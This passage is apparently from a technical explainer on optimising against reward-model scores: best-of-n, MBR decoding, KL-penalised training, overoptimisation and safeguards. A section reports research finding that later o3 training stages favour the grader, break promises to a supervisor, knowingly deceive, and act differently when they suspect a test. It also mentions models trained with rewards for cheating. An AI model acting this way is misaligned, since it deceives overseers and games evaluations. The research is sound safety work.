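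## Using the score to select or train

A check of the score covers only the responses collected for it. Using the score to select or train changes the mix of responses by favouring those that score highest, some of which are good and some overrated. How much users gain therefore depends on how strongly the developer optimises for the score and on the score's errors among the highest-scoring responses.

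### Best-of-n

The simplest use is best-of-n. The system draws *n* responses to a prompt, scores each one and returns

*ŷ* = the *yᵢ* with the highest *s*(*x*, *yᵢ*)

Selecting among responses by score doesn't change the model. Only the order of the scores within one prompt matters, so scores don't need to be comparable across prompts. The drawback is that the system generates *n* responses for every one it shows.

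If the score ranks bad answers highest, selecting by score gives them to many more users. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to the ibuprofen question resemble answer B, and the score puts those first. Without selection, 5% of users get such an answer. With best-of-16, 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, do, and with best-of-100, over 99% do.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also picks from *n* samples, but it scores each sample by comparing it with the others. It needs a function *u*(*y*, *y*′) that says how good *y* would be if *y*′ were the right answer. It returns

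*ŷ* = the *yᵢ* with the highest (1/*n*) Σⱼ *u*(*yᵢ*, *yⱼ*)

Nobody knows the right answer, so the method treats the model's own samples as guesses at it and picks the response that does best against the guesses on average. (Risk here means expected loss, so minimising it is the same as maximising expected utility.)

Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* with a request to describe a black hole to a five-year-old in at most five words. The samples are "Region of ultra dense spacetime", "Big hole in space" and "Dark hole in space". If *u* is the share of words in common, the two plain answers score 0.75 against each other and the technical one scores 0 against both. This rules out the technical answer, although the calculation doesn't use the fact that the answer is for a child. The other two tie, so choosing between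 them requires a finer measure than word overlap.

Wu and colleagues sampled 30 responses per prompt from each of five Llama models and chose among them with an LLM judge. Using the judge as a best-of-n scorer raised the models' average win rate against GPT-4's answers by 1.7 percentage points over greedy decoding, and using it as the function *u* in MBR decoding raised it by 3.6 points. They attribute the difference to judges assessing a response better when they have another answer to compare it with. Averaging may also help by breaking ties, since a judge that scores from 1 to 5 will give many of the 30 responses the same score. MBR decoding gained 1.3 points even when *u* only counted shared words. The models are old and the win rates come from another language model's judgments, so the size of these gains may not carry over to current systems.

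MBR decoding averages similarities, so their sizes matter as well as their order, whereas best-of-n uses only the order of its scores. For 30 samples, MBR needs 870 comparisons rather than the 30 scores best-of-n needs. It also depends on the model giving the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. It would probably discard the dangerous 5% of ibuprofen answers, because few other samples resemble them. But if 18 of 30 samples described ibuprofen as safe, their similarity to one another would raise their averages, and one of them would probably be selected.

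### Training with a penalty

Reinforcement learning builds the selection into the model. The model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the responses that scored better than expected more probable. Developers repeat this many times, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. Training then tries to maximise

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π, π₀)

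KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old one. It is the average of log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)) over the new policy's responses, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. For each prompt, the policy that maximises this total is

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

When 80 of 100 raters chose B over A, the Bradley-Terry fit put B's score ln 4 above A's. Suppose the original model returns A 90% of the time and B 10%. With β = 1, ideal training multiplies the odds of B by 4, which raises B's share to 31%. With β = 0.5, it multiplies the odds by 16, which raises B's share to 64%. With β = 0.1, the trained model almost never returns A.

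Doubling the gaps between the scores for one prompt has the same effect as halving β for that prompt. Training therefore requires gaps that are comparable across prompts, and comparing outputs for the same prompt does not ensure this.

KL divergence also measures how strongly best-of-*n* selects for the score. If no two responses tie, the divergence of best-of-*n* from the original model is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This is 0.19 for *n* = 2, 1.84 for *n* = 16 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000.

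### How much of a selected score is real

Suppose a response's score is its true utility plus an independent error, and the utility and error are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the response that best-of-16 selects scores about 2.5 on average.

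Its true utility is only about 1.25. A high score can come from high utility or from a lucky error, and selection favours both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

real share of the gain = variance of utility / (variance of utility + variance of error)

| Variance of the error | Average score of the best of 16 | Its average true utility |
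|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.25 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 0.79 |

Selecting with the worst scorer in the table raises that scorer's own scores the most and true utility the least, so a developer can't judge a scorer's quality by how far selection raises its scores. In this model, selecting from more outputs still always increases true utility. Best-of-1,000 would bring it to about 2.3 when the error variance is 1.

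### Heavy-tailed errors

That reassuring result can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rarer more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds *t* is 1/*t*² for any *t* above 1, while utility is normal as before. One response in 100 then has an error above 10, but only about one in 10²³ has a utility above 10. A response that scores 10 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary response with a large error, and its expected utility is about 0.3. The expected utility of a response that scores 100 is about 0.03. Best-of-100 typically finds a score of around 10 and best-of-10,000 one of around 100, so choosing from the larger sample raises the score but loses most of the gain in utility.

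Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of utility and their tail is heavy enough compared with utility's, then the expected utility of responses above a score threshold falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

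The KL penalty does not prevent this. In the same example, a policy could behave like the original model 99.99% of the time and otherwise return a response that scores a million. Its average score would rise by about 100, while its KL would stay below 0.002, a hundredth of the KL for best-of-2. Users would almost never see a difference. Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist whenever the original model's scores are heavy-tailed. But when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, loosening the penalty keeps raising true utility, as long as utility has no upper limit.

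Limited evidence suggests that real reward models are closer to the safe case. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the better one's scores for ordinary model output were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of tokens that it would score very highly. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. However, the errors are probably not independent of utility, and the proof that optimisation increases utility assumes they are.

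Best-of-n is also safer than training for some intermediate tails, where errors are heavy-tailed but become rare faster than any power of *t*, unlike the 1/*t*² in the example. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the selected score can then grow only as a power of log *n*, so best-of-n avoids the severe failure that a KL penalty permits.

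### When wrong answers vary more than right ones

Selection can also backfire with perfectly normal scores, if the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of right ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for questions with checkable answers. Let the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If μ_c is greater than μ_w but σ_w is greater than σ_c, best-of-n helps at first and then hurts. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

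*n*\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Suppose two scorers both give correct answers a mean score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers a mean of 0. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 under the first scorer and 1.25 under the second, *n*\* is about 7 for the first and about 3,000 for the second. The formula is only a rough guide, especially for small *n*, but the difference is very large. Yet the usual check would hardly distinguish the two scorers, because they score a correct answer above a wrong one 71% and 73% of the time.

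*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where stronger selection starts to lower true reward the "hacking threshold". It proves that, under fairly general conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, so a developer who finds the peak needn't look for a higher one at stronger selection.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

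Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall, which they called overoptimisation, with models from the GPT-3 family. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled pairs of responses, the team trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and they then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. With *d* for the square root of KL, the large model's score followed two curves:

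best-of-n: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

Both start at zero. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-*n*, true reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.25, the peak would be at *d* = 2, or about best-of-150, and the gain would fall back to zero at *d* = 4, or about best-of-24-million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

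Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the curves, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimise more. Since independent normal errors can't produce a decline, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length stops helping.

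Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits models trained directly on preferences with methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

These curves describe how a small model fails to copy a large one. They leave out the gap between raters' choices and what benefits users, because the large model's score was defined as correct. With real raters, the decline could begin earlier.

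### Forecasting the gain in human ratings

To draw such a curve, a developer has to optimise first and measure afterwards. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast the start of the curve from responses that several people have already rated. With *d* again for the square root of KL, their forecast is

gain in human rating = *A* *d* + *B* *d*²

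*A* is √2 times the correlation between the score and the human ratings, times the standard deviation of those ratings. *B* corrects for the curve's bend and is usually negative, because each further rise in the score improves the ratings less. The formula has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, but Choi and colleagues derive it mathematically for gentle optimisation, whereas Gao and colleagues fitted theirs to experiments with much stronger optimisation.

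They tested it on three reward models with SummEval's 1,600 summaries, using the average of eight people's ratings as the target. In each of 50 random splits, they estimated *A* and *B* from 480 summaries and forecast the gain on the other 1,120. They imitated optimisation without generating new text, by giving higher-scoring summaries more weight, following the exponential formula for ideal training, until the KL reached 0.1. The table gives the results in rating points, averaged over SummEval's four criteria.

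| Reward model | Actual gain | Forecast error with *A* alone | Forecast error with *A* and *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.067 | 0.0155 | 0.0113 |
| ArmoRM | 0.065 | 0.0136 | 0.0105 |
| DeBERTa | 0.050 | 0.0151 | 0.0113 |

The full forecast was off by about a sixth of the gain for Skywork and ArmoRM, and by nearly a quarter for DeBERTa. The bend matters most when a score stops being informative early. For Skywork and consistency, fitting to all the summaries gives *A* = 0.272 and *B* = −0.199. The *A* term alone predicts a gain of 0.086, while both terms together predict 0.066, which is close to the average gain of 0.067 on the held-out summaries.

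Choi and colleagues checked the forecasts only for very gentle optimisation, up to a KL of 0.1. Even best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19. A negative *B* means that the gains are slowing, but it doesn't predict where they will turn into losses. Real training also gains less than ideal reweighting. A small Qwen model trained with DPO gained 0.021, compared with 0.042 for ideal reweighting at the same KL, and the target in that test came from another reward model instead of people. For now, the method is best suited to rejecting a scorer before spending money on it, because a large step is unlikely to help much if the predicted gain from a small first step is close to zero.

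### Models that respond to the grader

The discussion so far assumes that selection finds the score's errors by accident. A trained model may also learn what its grader, the automated process that scores it, tends to reward, and aim for that. This is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

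In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the copies then write code in different styles, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

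They applied this to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later stages sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

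Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

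The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have shown an improvement. The result also held on a task about falsifying reports. These figures come from unreleased versions, and the invented documents may have made what the grader rewarded unusually prominent. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership. The method identified whom the model was trained to please in most cases, although the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations.

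Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to shift towards the grader. On one coding-style choice, the shift was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an ordinary open model, and 86 points for a version trained with rewards for cheating on tests. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

### What good scoring by language models proves

For years, some researchers expected that specifying what people value would be one of the main obstacles to safe AI. In an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. The genie may grant the wish by throwing her out. Every wish leaves out conditions that a person would take for granted, and nobody could list them all.

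Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have largely overcome this obstacle. Asked whether an outcome is good, GPT-4 usually gives about the same answer as an ordinary person, and anyone can check that answer. A near-future model could therefore serve as an adequate "human value function". By adequate, Barnett means that the model judges about as well as a human. He considers it unfair to demand more, because the older essays were about capturing the judgments that people already make. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

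Much of the evidence on LLM judges supports this. In UtilityBench, LLM judges ranked the harm from wrong answers much as graduate students did, without a hand-written list of harms. Reward models trained on ordinary comparisons have also helped produce assistants that people find useful and that rarely take requests too literally.

Critics reply that the hard part is scoring the outputs a strong optimiser finds that no one thought to test, rather than familiar cases. It might find a response designed to look good, which people would approve even though it was bad for them. The two scorers with nearly equal accuracy and very different turning points show that such a gap is possible in principle. The medical model trained on a rubric shows it in practice, since its checklist score rose while its score on physicians' criteria fell by half. However, Kwa and colleagues' search found no wildly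 overrated outputs, though they searched only one reward model in this way and used a fairly simple method.

Barnett's own definition of the problem partly supports the critics, because it requires a utility function "that can be optimized safely", whereas the evidence about GPT-4 concerns questions that people might ordinarily ask. Matching human judgment is also a modest standard where people are badly informed. For example, a function that perfectly reproduced the judgment of the 80 raters who preferred answer B would recommend ibuprofen.

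The critics' other reply is that recognising what is valuable differs from acting on it. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, gives the analogy of people who understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, a late version of o3 recalled that leadership wanted honesty, described its own plan as deception, and went ahead with it. This doesn't refute Barnett, who sets motivation aside, but it does mean that a good scoring function would leave a large part of the problem unsolved.

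On the evidence so far, Barnett is right that nobody needs to write out human values by hand, and a language model's judgment is good enough for weak optimisation, such as choosing among a few samples. We don't yet know whether that judgment would stay reliable under strong optimisation. To find out, knowledgeable people would have to examine the highest-scoring outputs that an extensive search can find, but most comparisons of models with human judges use ordinary outputs.

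### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to optimise less, with a smaller *n*, a larger β or an earlier end to training. This keeps responses close to the kind on which somebody checked the score, but gives up some real improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better true reward at the same KL distance. KL is also a poor warning sign, because in the heavy-tailed example the score rose enormously while KL barely changed. A few responses with extremely high scores are a better sign. Capping the score removes the incentive to produce them, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case.

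A developer can also use data to set the limit. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a small audited set of responses to estimate how true utility varies with score rank, and signals when to stop raising *n*. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts the strength of selection for each prompt based on how the prompt's highest scores are distributed. This method needs no human labels at run time, but the distribution alone can't show whether the top scores reflect true utility.

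Averaging several scorers reduces the errors that they don't share. Suppose four scorers each have an independent error with variance 1. Their average has an error variance of 0.25, so the true gain from best-of-16 rises from 1.25 to 1.58, as in the table above. If half of each scorer's error variance is common to all four, the gain is only 1.39. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical justification for such averaging in training, and finds that the effect of a flawed score there grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. Growing disagreement between the scorers about the selected responses is a warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence of safety, because scorers trained on similar data may all overrate long answers.

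Fresh human ratings can catch errors that all the scorers share. They have to cover responses from the optimised system, since older ratings are a poor guide to new kinds of text. Developers can also use the fresh ratings to retrain the reward model in several rounds. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training run of length *d* into *k* rounds adds *b* *d* log *k* to the final true reward, assuming that the constants stay the same and the distances are additive. Going from one round to four would then help as much as going from four to sixteen. Retraining in rounds reduces the later decline but doesn't recover the part of the gain lost to random error.

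The clearest sign of overoptimisation is that the score keeps rising while fresh ratings level off or fall. If the score and the ratings both level off, training may instead have stalled on a bad response with a middling score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that this can happen because the model improves by moving towards such a response and then lingers there. A developer might conclude that the model can do no better, when correcting the score for that kind of response would let training continue.

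Ratings won't reveal a score's mistake if the raters make the same mistake. For example, OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update partly because users approved of it, then soon withdrew it. Raters who know the subject are less likely to share such mistakes.

Even expert checks can be less reliable for a model that responds to its grader, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a check. Højmark and colleagues saw models treat a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and side with the user because they expected that choice to earn the reward. Such a model would look safe if evaluators only questioned or observed it. A better test is to change the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. The model fails if its behaviour then changes greatly. This test requires fine-tuning copies of the model, so only developers and outsiders with access to the weights or a fine-tuning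 service can run it.
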